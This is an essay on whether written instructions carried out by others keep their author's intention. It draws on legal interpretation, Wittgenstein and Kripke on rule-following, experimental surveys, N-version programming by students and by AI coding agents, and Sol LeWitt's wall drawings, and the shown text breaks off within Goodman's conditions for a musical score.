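# Do Written Instructions Carried Out by Others Preserve the Author's Intention?

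## What does it mean for a written instruction to preserve its author's intention?

A written instruction specifies what other people should do or what result they should bring about, often when they cannot ask its writer questions. Examples include recipes, statutes, wills, program requirements, the directions assistants follow to paint an artist's wall drawing, and the tasks people give to AI agents (AI models that act through tools over many steps). Such a text is a specification. Its author is the person or body whose intention it should convey, and its executor is the person or machine that carries it out. An instruction preserves the author's intention when the author would accept the executor's result as what they wanted. Fidelity is the rate at which this happens.

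The standard example comes from Francis Lieber's *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, an 1839 treatise on interpreting laws and other texts. Lieber imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". The servant cannot obey without interpreting. He has to work out that he should go now or after finishing his other work, that the money is for the meat and not a present, and that he should buy the kind of meat this household usually puts in its soup, at the best quality a fair price will get, from the family's usual butcher or at least a stall not far out of the way. He must also understand that he should return the change to the housekeeper, add nothing unpleasant or harmful to the meat, and leave it for the family to eat. The order is spoken, but Lieber held that understanding constitutions and treaties requires the same rules, and others besides. Eskridge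 (1995), in *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, notes that the most widely read twentieth-century textbooks on statutory interpretation reproduce the example.

Even with all eight points written into it, the order would still have needed interpretation, because each point raises its own questions, such as which price is fair and how far is too far. Lieber saw no end to such additions and concluded that an author must at some point rely on the executor's common sense and good faith. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly describes the general principles of AI systems as needing interpretation before they settle a particular case.

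Lieber also claimed that piling up specifications makes a text more obscure. The soupmeat order supports only the weaker claim that the list can never be complete, and a housekeeper who adds the butcher's name has probably helped. But very long texts do fail on points that their authors overlooked. William Hammond, who edited the 1880 edition of Lieber's book, added the case of a steamboat boiler that burst on the Thames in 1838 and killed a fireman. The coroner's jury described the accident at enormous length, down to the ten gallons of scalding water and the half bushel of hot cinders. The Court of Queen's Bench still found the text fatally defective, because the jurors had not stated when the explosion happened or when the man died. They had written that he died "instantly", but the judges took this to mean "instantly after", which did not fix a time of death.

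### From intention to outcome

Lieber traced the difficulty to the lack of direct contact between minds. People can communicate only through signs, most often words. An author's intention must therefore pass through a text, the executor's reading of it, and an action before it becomes an outcome, and part of it can be lost at each step.

An author may choose the wrong words for what they intend. Lieber mentions writers who are illiterate, who do not know how word order changes meaning, or who write in great excitement. The intention may also have gaps before anyone writes it down. In *The Courts and the Congress*, a 1998 essay on how judges should read statutes, Strauss points out that even a well-meaning legislature has imperfect foresight and does not know all the meanings its words could have.

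Readers can misinterpret even a sound text. Lieber describes a criminal case in which two equally credible witnesses disagreed under oath: one swore to a bench covered with blood, the other to a table and no bench. Both had seen the same object, which was high and wide for a bench and low and narrow for a table. Words can also mean different things to different readers. In *Interpretive Communities*, Blatt (2001) gives the example of "spirit", which means one thing to a painter and another to a minister. He uses the term "interpretive community" for the shared understanding of a text's readers. Sometimes circumstances change while the words stay the same, as when railways arrived in countries whose old laws used the word "highway".

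*A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* describes a game that expresses these two links in numbers. The first player sees a probability, say 63 percent, and must convey it by choosing from a fixed list of phrases. If she picks "likely" and the second player reads it and estimates 70 percent, the error is 7 percentage points. (These figures illustrate the rules and are not findings.) The error alone does not show at which link the meaning was lost. Perhaps most people use "likely" for about 70 percent and the first player had no closer phrase on her list, or perhaps most people use it for about 63 percent and the second player misread it.

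A servant who has understood the order perfectly may still pick up the wrong parcel or pocket the change, in which case the failure occurs between reading and acting. Or he may do everything right and the meat spoils on the way home. Eskridge observes that the order seems straightforward because the housekeeper and servant start from the same assumptions, and those assumptions stay true during the errand. Neither of them controls whether the assumptions stay true. Errors can also cancel out. If the housekeeper confuses the names of two cuts and the servant confuses them in the same way, the right meat arrives. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that any particular step went right.

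### What the text permits and what the author would accept

Let *P* be the set of outcomes that the text permits and *A* the set of outcomes that the author would accept. If every member of *P* is also in *A*, anyone who follows the text will produce an outcome the author would accept, however little he knows about the author. This can hold even when *P* is large. For example, a housekeeper who would be happy with any cut of meat her order allows has left the servant discretion to choose among them.

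An instruction is underspecified when it permits outcomes its author would not accept, so someone can follow it and still disappoint the author. It is overspecified when it forbids outcomes the author would have welcomed. The same instruction can have both faults. In the worst case, it permits no outcome the author would accept, and literal compliance (doing what the words require, whether or not the author wanted it) guarantees failure.

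Suppose a butcher sells ten cuts of meat. The order permits six of them, the housekeeper would accept four, and three are in both sets.

| | Housekeeper would accept | Housekeeper would not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order permits | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Order forbids | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

A servant who picks at random among the permitted cuts succeeds with probability |*P* ∩ *A*| / |*P*| = 3/6 = 1/2. A servant who knows the household picks one of the three cuts that are in both sets, and always succeeds. Both servants have the same text, so fidelity depends on both the text and the executor. With no order at all, a servant picking at random from all ten cuts would succeed with probability 4/10. In this example, the wording adds ten percentage points and knowledge of the household adds another fifty. The same calculation with other numbers would give different contributions.

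The wording rules out the fourth acceptable cut, which does no harm as long as the butcher has one of the other three. If he has sold out of those three, a servant who follows the order comes home with the wrong meat or none, while one who disobeys it and buys the fourth cut pleases the housekeeper. Tighter wording can make this worse. Suppose she adds a clause that rules out the three unwanted cuts but also, by accident, two of the wanted ones. The random servant's fidelity rises from 50% to 100%, but he may now buy only one cut, and he fails whenever the butcher does not have it.

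### Three standards of success

All of this assumes that the set *A* is known. In practice, people do not always compare an execution with the same thing when they judge whether it succeeded.

Some judge the result by the instruction's words rather than by what its author meant. In 1899 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in a passage quoted by Strauss that judges ask what a statute means and do not ask what the legislature meant. Contract law takes a similar approach. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) cites *Embry v. Hargadine* (1907) for the rule that a simple sentence can bind two parties who later disagree about its meaning, if a reasonable person could have understood it as the aggrieved party did. The rule protects people who have only the other party's words to rely on. Applying it may be less mechanical than it sounds, because the reasonable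 reader supplies unwritten terms from the situation. Holmes himself, as a Supreme Court justice, used the legislative history of a statute that his dissenting colleagues thought clear from its text.

Another standard is what the author had in mind when writing. Lieber defined interpretation as the art of finding the sense that words were intended by their author to convey. He left room for the first standard, though. A teacher correcting a pupil's clumsy sentence is right to insist on what the words mean by general usage, because the lesson is about using words. But when a speaker only wants to get an idea across, the idea counts, however badly he has expressed it.

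A third standard is the author's own judgement on seeing the result. Unlike the second, it covers circumstances that nobody foresaw when the instruction was written. Its weakness is that people often misreport their own choices. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials the experimenter had swapped the pictures by sleight of hand. People reported the swap in only 13 percent of those trials, and in most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The paper also offers evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people can detect a swap without reporting it, so the 13 percent may understate what they notice. Even so, an executor who relies on what the author says may receive approval for something the author would not have picked.

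In real disputes, the words of an instruction usually conflict with its purpose. A US statute required automatic couplers on railroad "cars", and in 1902 a federal appeals court held that locomotives did not need them; the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1904. The Congressional Research Service (2018) discusses a similar hypothetical, in which a mother drives a minivan full of young soccer players into a park where vehicles are banned. Many readers would say the rule keeps her out, but the officials who enforce it must still decide whether to rely on its text or its purpose.

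The three standards can each call for a different outcome. Suppose the housekeeper writes "shin of beef" while picturing brisket, because she has confused the two names, and a guest who does not eat beef arrives after the servant has left. Shin fits her words, brisket fits what she had in mind, and mutton is what she would now be pleased to see. In terms of the two sets, the first standard requires only that the outcome lie in *P*, while the second and third define *A* differently. A servant who always brings brisket scores perfectly on one version of *A* and zero on the other, so a figure for fidelity means little unless whoever measured it names the standard.

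### Agreement between executors

Agreement between executors does not measure their fidelity to the author's intention, though comparing their results is a natural check when nobody can consult the author. If two servants choose independently and at random among the six permitted cuts, they bring back the same one a sixth of the time, although each satisfies the housekeeper half the time. If they know the household and choose the same way among the three good cuts, they match only a third of the time, although both always satisfy her.

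Now suppose that everyone in town takes "soupmeat" to mean one particular cut, which the order permits but this family cannot stand. Every servant returns with that cut, so they agree perfectly without any fidelity to the author's intention. Blatt's idea of interpretive communities explains how this can happen, since the people carrying out an instruction may share a background with one another that they do not share with its author.

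Software engineers have tested the matter directly. Some had proposed that several people write the same program separately from one specification, run the versions side by side and trust the majority. The scheme relies on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from a specification that the researchers had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. Each program ran on a million random inputs, and the researchers counted a failure when it crashed or when any of its 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

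Individually, the 27 programs were very good. Six never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Programs counted as failing together may have given different wrong answers, so the figures do not show how often comparing outputs would have missed the error. They still weaken an argument that Knight and Leveson describe as common at the time, that testers may take an output as correct whenever two versions agree. A joint failure is also not necessarily evidence that the programmers misread the requirements. They gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, and people can understand a hard requirement correctly and still make the same mistake in carrying it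 out.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote from the same specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Agreement between programs still provided some information. A single program failed on about 387 inputs on average, a majority vote among three programs failed on about 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Independent programs would have done far better. A vote among three goes wrong only if at least two fail on the same input. For independent programs, the chance of that is roughly three times the square of 387 in a million, or less than one expected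 failure in the whole test.

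## Can a text settle how it is to be carried out?

Ludwig Wittgenstein and John Searle argued, on different grounds, that rewriting the ambiguous points in a specification can never fully settle how to carry it out, because no text contains everything that connects it with what people do. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, Wittgenstein imagines someone sending a shopper out with a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens a drawer labelled "apples", finds "red" on a chart that pairs colour words with samples, and counts to five, taking out one matching apple at each number. Hauptli (2014), in his *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, asks how the shopkeeper knows to look up the colour, since the slip contains no such instruction. Wittgenstein's only answer was that explanations come to an end somewhere.

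### The pupil who adds two

Sections 185 to 201 of the book develop the point with arithmetic, where instructions should leave the least room for dispute. A teacher trains a pupil to continue number series on orders such as "+1" and "+2". Given "+2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6, and he passes every test up to 1000. When the teacher has him continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, and he sincerely answers that he went on in the same way. He understands her order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6.

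The argument that Wittgenstein built around this pupil runs roughly as follows.

1. The examples fit more than one rule. The teacher's rule and the pupil's give the same 501 numbers from 0 to 1000, and so do infinitely many others. Further examples would only rule out the pupils who diverge early.
2. The teacher's thoughts when she gave the order do not single out one rule either. She meant him to write 1002 after 1000, but she was probably not thinking of that step, and if she was, there were countless other steps she was not thinking of.
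3. She can give him a second rule that explains how to apply the first. But he may misapply the second rule too, and then he needs a third. An interpretation, Wittgenstein wrote, hangs in the air along with the thing it interprets.
4. So if following a rule always meant interpreting it, a person could make any action fit any rule. He could equally make any action conflict with it, and there would be no difference between obeying and disobeying.
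5. People do tell obeying from disobeying. There must therefore be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and it shows in what people call following the rule or breaking it in actual cases.

Wittgenstein's argument is a *reductio*. He assumed that understanding an order means interpreting it, derived an absurd result, and so rejected the assumption.

His remarks on the teacher also bear on what an author's intention is. She intended 1002, although she had never thought of that number, because she would have said "1002" if anyone had asked. An intention can therefore cover cases that its author never considered. It may also leave some cases undecided. If a butcher offers a housekeeper a cut she has never heard of, she may have no answer ready, and then there is no fact yet about whether she would accept it.

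### Kripke's sceptic

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drew a more disturbing conclusion from the same passages. He imagined that he had never added numbers as large as 57, and defined an operation called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

A sceptic now asks Kripke for 68 + 57, and Kripke answers 125. The sceptic suggests that in the past Kripke meant quus by "plus", so he should answer 5 to stay faithful to that meaning. What fact about Kripke shows that the sceptic is wrong?

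His past answers fit both operations. He may recall a general instruction he gave himself, such as to put two heaps of marbles together and count them, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. He may point out that he was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long to take in within a lifetime. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes in sums, so what somebody would answer cannot define what he should answer. No feeling that accompanies the word "plus" determines the right answers either. The sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that he means one thing rather than another.

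The sceptic's argument goes much further than the usual complaint that a text conveys its author's intention badly. If the sceptic is right, nothing in the author's mind was definite enough to convey. Kripke proposed, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that people stop looking for a fact about what someone meant and ask instead when a community counts him as adding. It does so when his answers agree with those of its members often enough.

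Many philosophers deny that Wittgenstein accepted the paradox. John McDowell, in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), pointed out that Wittgenstein states the paradox and immediately, in the same section, calls it a misunderstanding, for the reason given in step 5 above. People who have learned to use signposts walk the way a post points, without choosing among theories of what it could mean. Wittgenstein held that a signpost can guide someone only where people use signposts regularly, as a custom.

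McDowell's reply is the better reading of the text, and it removes the threat that nobody ever means anything definite. But it gives an author limited reassurance, because a custom works among the people trained in it, and the reply gives no way to tell in advance how far a particular executor's training matches the author's. Tests may not reveal a mismatch, since the pupil had passed every one his teacher set.

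### The steak and its background

In *Literal Meaning* (1978), Searle argued that the literal meaning of a sentence applies only against a set of background assumptions, and so is not independent of context. In a later book he gave the example of a customer who tells a waiter, "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes." The customer is speaking literally, but he takes it for granted, and would not think to say, that the restaurant should not send the meal to his house, set the steak in concrete, or stuff it into his pockets.

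Searle made the same point about single words. A man told to cut the grass has not obeyed if he stabs it with a knife, nor has a man told to cut the cake if he runs a lawnmower over it. Yet "cut" does not seem to have two meanings here, as "bank" does in "river bank" and "savings bank". People can tell which kind of cutting is meant from common knowledge about lawns and cakes.

Searle, like Lieber, thought that a customer could not write all his assumptions into the order, because the list would never end and each addition would bring assumptions of its own. If the order requires that nothing enclose the steak, the waiter has to know that a pastry crust might count as enclosing it and the walls of the restaurant do not.

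Defenders of context-free meaning reply that a steak in concrete does satisfy the sentence, and that the customer's complaint is only that he did not get what he meant by it. They rely on Paul Grice's distinction, in *Meaning* (1957), between what words mean and what a speaker means by using them. On Grice's account, a speaker means something when he intends to produce some effect in his hearers partly through their recognising that intention.

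In lectures in 1967, Grice explained how hearers work out what a speaker means from the words. They assume that the speaker is cooperating by saying what he believes, giving as much information as they need, and keeping to the point. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher asked to recommend a student for a philosophy job writes only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The reader infers that the teacher thinks little of the student's philosophy, since he must know more and have a reason for leaving it out. Grice thought that the same expectations govern actions. Someone helping to mend a car should hand over four screws when the job needs four, not two or six.

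Whether Searle or his opponents are right about sentences hardly matters to the waiter, who needs to know about restaurants either way. On Searle's view, the set of outcomes that the order permits does not exist until somebody supplies the assumptions. His opponents think that the set already exists and includes many outcomes in which the steak is ruined. Grice's account describes how the waiter can use what he knows to work out what the customer wants, but it works only if he is trying to cooperate. An executor who exploits a loophole may understand what the author wants and choose not to do it.

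### Whether a longer text helps

Suppose the teacher rewrites her order: "Add exactly two each time, whatever number you have reached, including numbers above 1000." A pupil who thought the step changed at 1000 will now write 1002. A pupil who reads "two" or "each time" in some unusual way will not, and the teacher can always imagine such a pupil. The extra words prevent a real mistake, but they don't end the regress.

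Wittgenstein himself allowed, in section 87 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, that an explanation only has to prevent misunderstandings that would arise without it, not every misunderstanding he could imagine. He added that a signpost is in order if it does its job in normal circumstances.

Both arguments establish that a text alone never suffices. Any wording has some reading that would defeat the author's intention, and only something outside the text (training, custom, knowledge of kitchens and lawns) keeps the executor from adopting that reading. Because the arguments concern only what is possible, they do not establish that executors usually go wrong. Wittgenstein's pupil is imaginary, and readers find him strange because the pupils they know write 1002, just as the waiters they know do not serve steaks in concrete. How often executors succeed depends on how much they share with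 the author, and can be learned only by observation.

A rule about how to read rules can work in practice, although in theory it starts the regress. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz ran two experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy for a litigant swayed them less when Katz told them to follow the plain meaning of a law than when he told them to use another approach, such as looking to the legislature's intention. The participants evidently knew how to act on an instruction to read plainly.

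### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued over a version of the same problem since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated it in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. He thought the rule has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful cases. An ordinary car lies in the core, and Hart thought anyone could see, without asking what the rule is for, that it forbids cars. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars lie in the penumbra, where the wording does not settle whether they are forbidden and an official has to decide.

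Fuller replied with an example in which some local patriots want to mount a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is as much a vehicle as any on the road. Fuller thought that the rule obviously did not forbid the memorial, and that people can see this only by considering the rule's purpose. He held that they also consider its purpose when they conclude that the rule excludes ordinary cars, but they reach that conclusion too quickly to notice.

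He added a rule against sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest two men under it. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has broken the rule as written, though it was probably meant to stop the man with the pillow and not the passenger.

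Hart's side can fairly reply that the truck is a vehicle, so it does break the rule, and the town should make an exception or change the wording. Whether an act breaks a rule is a separate question from what officials should do about it. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that most legal theorists seem to think Hart was right. The reviewer had agreed with them but changed sides after reading an article on the debate by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer.

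Wittgenstein's argument does not refute Hart, because Hart's core does not require words that interpret themselves. It is enough that everyone in town learned to call cars vehicles. But they also learned why towns put up such signs, and for the truck these two lessons lead to different answers. A park keeper deciding whether to let the truck in cannot tell from the word "vehicle" which lesson to follow.

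Asking the sign's author would not quite settle Fuller's question either. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020), Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida point out that by "purpose" Fuller meant the morally good end that the rule should serve, not what the rule-maker had in mind. If the author's reasons were bad, an executor who follows Fuller may therefore depart from the author's intention as well as from the words.

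Following the words can also be justified even when they give the wrong result. Schauer argues that deciding by the text takes less time and fewer resources, and that officials who look for the best outcome in every case may make more mistakes overall than those who simply apply the rule. People who disagree about what is good can still predict what a literal reader will do.

### How lay people choose between words and purpose

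Struchiner and his co-authors tested whether people apply a rule's wording or its purpose. They told 272 volunteers that a restaurant owner had banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance, after one ran about, jumped and barked. Each volunteer then judged whether the customer had broken the rule in four of eight incidents, and rated from 1 to 7 how clearly the thing in each incident was a dog and how clearly it bothered people.

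| What the customer brought | Said the rule was broken | Was it a dog? | Did it bother customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Quiet dog in a purse | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Stuffed dog (taxidermy) | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

People mostly judged by the rule's words rather than its purpose. Ninety percent said that a quiet dog that bothered hardly anyone broke the rule, while only 27 percent said the same of a robot that ran around annoying people. Neither the text nor the stated purpose explains their answers about the guide dog. They rated it much like the quiet dog on both questions, but only about half as many thought that its owner had broken the rule. Perhaps they knew that restaurants usually admit guide dogs and assumed that the restaurant's owner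 did not mean to exclude them, which would be an example of what Searle calls the background.

In a second study, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including a ban on shoes in the house to keep the floor clean. Wearing new shoes that leave no dirt breaks the text of this rule but not its purpose, and walking in with muddy bare feet does the reverse. The estimated chance that a volunteer saw a violation was 62 percent when an act broke only the text, 22 percent when it broke only the purpose, 93 percent when it broke both and 4 percent when it broke neither. A ban on vehicles in the park was the only rule that did not fit the pattern. The researchers used a toy car as the case that broke only the text, but most people did not think it was a car.

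But the preference for words depended on how the researchers asked. In a further study, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that someone had broken a rule. When the researchers did not also ask about moral blame, acts that broke only the text and acts that broke only the purpose both scored 3.5. When they did ask, acts that broke only the text scored 4.6, and acts that broke only the purpose still scored 3.5. The likely reason is that people who can give their moral view in one answer feel free to treat the other as a question about wording. Someone who asks only "did he follow the instruction?" may get an answer that mixes moral judgment with a reading of the words. All these volunteers came through social media and many had legal training, so the percentages may not apply to the general public.

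Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, tested the preference more widely, with 5,794 people across several studies, including a survey in 15 countries. According to Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), one rule in the survey was meant to prevent accidents and punished any driver whose breath showed a trace of alcohol. A driver who had used mouthwash would violate the rule's text but not its purpose, while the reverse would be true of a driver on ecstasy. People generally favoured the text, though how strongly varied a good deal between countries, and legal experts favoured it more than others did.

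The researchers then had pairs of people play a game that rewarded them for reaching the same verdict without communicating. This made them keep more closely to the rule's literal meaning, which both players can easily find even if their moral views differ. But they were rewarded only for matching each other, so they had no reason to work out what the rule's author wanted. An organisation that rewards its staff for consistent rulings may get literal rulings for the same reason.

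### The babysitter and the credit card

Most of these rules forbid something, but an author who delegates a task usually gives permission or sets a goal. The best-known test of such an instruction comes from the US Supreme Court. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court struck down a plan to cancel student debt. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress before an agency takes a step of great economic or political importance. Justice Amy Coney Barrett defended the doctrine as common sense about language. She imagined a parent who leaves for the weekend, hands the babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thought that the parent's words covered the trip, but that a reasonable reader would not take them to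 authorise it without some further sign from the parent.

Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, presented the case to 475 Americans. Each read one of five endings, said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the response was. A replication with 445 people followed.

| What the babysitter did | Said it violated the instruction | In the replication | Reasonableness (first study) |
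|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch together | 0% | 0% | 6.8 |
| Played cards with the children and did not use the credit card | 49% | 30% | 5.8 |
| Took them to the amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.7 |
| Used the card only to rent a film that he watched alone | 89% | 81% | 3.3 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 3.1 |

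(For the babysitter who rented a film for himself, the article gives 89 percent in one place and figures that imply 85 percent in another.)

Ninety-two percent of participants thought that the amusement-park trip followed the instruction. In the first study, 90 percent thought the same of the alligator, although they rated it unreasonable. Participants were stricter about a babysitter who did less than the words required. Half thought that playing cards violated the instruction, even though the children had fun and most participants found the choice quite reasonable.

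Josh Blackman, a law professor writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that parents would see it differently, and that a road trip with a hotel would need express permission. In the replication, 7 percent of parents and 10 percent of people who had hired a babysitter thought the trip violated the instruction, which gives his objection little support. Squitieri argues in *Placing Legal Context in Context* that such surveys confuse the facts surrounding an instruction with its legal context, so a result about babysitters does not apply to statutes. His argument may save Barrett's doctrine, but it means giving up her claim that the example shows how people ordinarily talk.

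The answers also depended on how the question was worded. In the replication, 92 percent of readers thought the babysitter who went to the park had followed the instruction, and 85 percent thought the instruction had authorised the trip. Only 57 percent thought an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow what he did. Every version of the story also ended with the children having fun, which may have made readers more forgiving.

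Ilan Wurman, a legal scholar who defends the doctrine, had suggested the last two questions. He also suggested asking whether the parent had intended the instruction to cover such a trip. That question is the closest to fidelity, but Tobia and his co-authors did not include it. Their results show that most people think the trip literally complies with the instruction, but not how many of those people would expect the parent to be pleased on seeing the credit card bill.

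## Do different people following the same text produce the same thing?

The American artist Sol LeWitt (1928–2007) wrote instructions for wall drawings and usually had other people carry them out. Williams College's *Sol LeWitt (1928-2007)* counts 1,254 wall drawings and reports that hundreds of assistants, artists and students learned to make them. Roberts (2012) explains in *Like a musical score* that a museum that buys one gets the plans for it and no object. Drafters, LeWitt's term for the people who did the drawing, make it again for each temporary exhibition, and several museums can show the same work at once. People can therefore compare several results from one text, and for nearly forty years LeWitt could see them too.

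LeWitt's first wall drawing, Wall Drawing 1 (1968), is one of the most exact. It consists of two large squares divided into smaller ones. Each small square on the left contains parallel straight lines in one of four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals), and the small squares on the right contain every combination of two directions. The wall may be rougher or larger and the lines a little darker from one version to the next, but the pattern stays the same.

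Wall Drawing 35, which LeWitt wrote in 1970 for an exhibition at Oberlin College in Ohio, leaves much more to the drafters. He asked for any number of straight lines in hard pencil, each at a right angle to the one before. At least two people had to do this on different walls, and none could see another's drawing before finishing their own. The drafters decided where to start, how long to make each line and when to stop. Two students carried it out, and the exhibition's curator told Roberts that their drawings looked different. LeWitt had set the work up to produce differences, so this isn't evidence that the students departed from his intention.

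In 1967, before his first wall drawing, Sol LeWitt wrote that the artist makes all the decisions beforehand and "the execution is a perfunctory affair". But in 1971 he told an interviewer that he liked it when a drawing came out in a way he had not foreseen.

Drafters found room for interpretation even in tightly written instructions. For Wall Drawing 32, LeWitt asked two people in separate rooms to draw parallel lines an eighth of an inch apart within a 36-inch square. His wording allowed two ways of placing the diagonals, but a diagram underneath showed which one he meant. Richards Jarden, a student at an art college in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and his teacher Gerald Ferguson noticed that LeWitt had not said the two rooms should be in the same building, so each man drew his half in his own apartment, in different parts of town. Roberts thinks LeWitt probably never found out.

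### Fifty dots and a repainted wall

In 1971 LeWitt sent the same college instructions for ten prints. For one print, the instructions were to place fifty small dots at random and then "connect each dot with a straight line." Tim Zuck, a student, dropped rubber washers on paper to place the dots and joined each dot to the next from left to right. The result looked like a stock-market chart. LeWitt had meant for lines to connect every dot to every other dot.

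The two readings produce very different pictures. Zuck's method takes 49 lines, while LeWitt's takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. Joining the dots in pairs would also fit the wording, and would take only 25 lines.

LeWitt hesitated to sign this print and another, by Jarden, but soon accepted both because the students had done what he asked. Later that year he reused the idea for a wall drawing in Boston, this time specifying that every point should connect to every other point. He also told an interviewer that year that when his instructions were not specific enough, drafters sometimes did things that "totally destroy my aesthetic", though it usually worked out well.

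LeWitt reacted differently to Wall Drawing 271, a work with black circles, a red grid, yellow arcs from the four corners and blue arcs from the midpoints of the four sides. Drafters completed it at Dia:Beacon, a museum in New York State, in spring 2007, then roughened the wall, repainted it and drew everything again. Joe Scanlan (2009) writes in *A Sol LeWitt wall drawer* that they did so "Because Sol said so." He guesses that LeWitt may have wanted to keep people alert, or may have thought that a group works best when one member has the courage to tell the others what to do.

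Scanlan presents this as a case in which everyone followed the guidelines and the result still was not good enough. If so, the text did not specify enough. LeWitt had also kept a veto that was not part of the text, and an author who can reject a result has less need to describe it fully in advance.

More words could have replaced LeWitt's veto for the fifty dots, because he knew what he meant and needed only one more clause. For Wall Drawing 271, it depends on what bothered him. If the arcs were too faint, he could have added a sentence about pencil pressure or materials. If he recognised the fault only when he saw it, he could not have written that sentence beforehand. Or the drafters may have made a mistake, in which case the text was not the problem. Scanlan's account does not show which of these happened.

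He does say that LeWitt seldom rejected a drawing, which suggests that LeWitt usually found the drafters' work acceptable. But Roberts describes LeWitt as shy and reluctant to criticise, so he may have let some disappointing drawings stand. LeWitt also judged the students' prints by his written instructions but the drafters' work at Dia:Beacon by what he wanted to see, so a count of his rejections would mix two standards.

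### What the drafters know

Authors can veto results only while they are alive. In 2008, the year after LeWitt died, more than fifty assistants, local artists, interns and students made the wall drawings for a large retrospective at the Massachusetts Museum of Contemporary Art (MASS MoCA). PBS NewsHour's *Sol LeWitt* (2008) reported that the drawings would stay up for at least 25 years. One of them was Wall Drawing 46, whose instruction reads "Vertical lines, not straight, not touching, covering the wall evenly."

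LeWitt's instructions leave it to the drafters to decide how far a line should stray from straight and how much bare wall still counts as even. Someone who had made wall drawings while LeWitt was alive would have seen some of the choices he accepted, and could pass them on to a new student. Scanlan notes that LeWitt did not think just anyone could make his work, although the instructions look as if anyone could follow them.

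Some of what drafters know is ordinary craft. The instructions for Wall Drawing 127 are for one person to draw the longest possible line without lifting the pencil from the wall. Matt Mullican, who drew it in California in 1972, realised that a normal pencil would soon go blunt, so he bought a mechanical one. He also put a chair against the wall so he could rest without lifting the pencil, and he kept going for a day. A drafter who had not thought of using a mechanical pencil would have followed the same instructions and drawn a much shorter line.

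Training probably makes the results more alike and closer to what LeWitt wanted, but the evidence is anecdotal. The obvious test would be to give trained drafters and newcomers the same text and ask LeWitt which drawings he accepted, but this is impossible now that he has died.

The artist Casey Reas used computers instead of drafters. For *{Software} Structures* (2004), a project on the Whitney Museum's website, he wrote programs that carry out three of LeWitt's wall drawings. He then wrote some short texts of his own and invited three other programmers to turn one of them into software. In that text, a hundred circles of small to medium size drift across a surface, each in its own direction and all at the same slow speed, and the programmer has to display their intersections. A program with the same starting values will draw the same picture every time, which removes the variation that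 comes from drawing by hand. But each programmer first had to decide how slow "slow" is, what an intersection looks like and what happens when a circle reaches the edge, and they produced visibly different works.

### Goodman's conditions for a score

LeWitt often compared his instructions to musical scores. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a score's main function is to identify a work from one performance to the next. The score has to determine which performances are of the work, and a performance has to determine the score it follows. A listener could then write down the score from a performance, and another orchestra playing from that copy would still be performing the same work.

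Goodman thought this works only if the score is written in a notation that meets five conditions. A notation has characters, such as the written note for middle C, and things that comply with them, such as the sound of middle C.

1. No mark belongs to more than one character. Every copy of a character is then as good as any other.
2. People can tell, at least in principle, which characters a mark does not belong to. This would fail if any difference in the length of a line, however tiny, made it a different character, since no measurement is perfectly precise.
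3. Each character is unambiguous, so the same things comply with it on every occasion.
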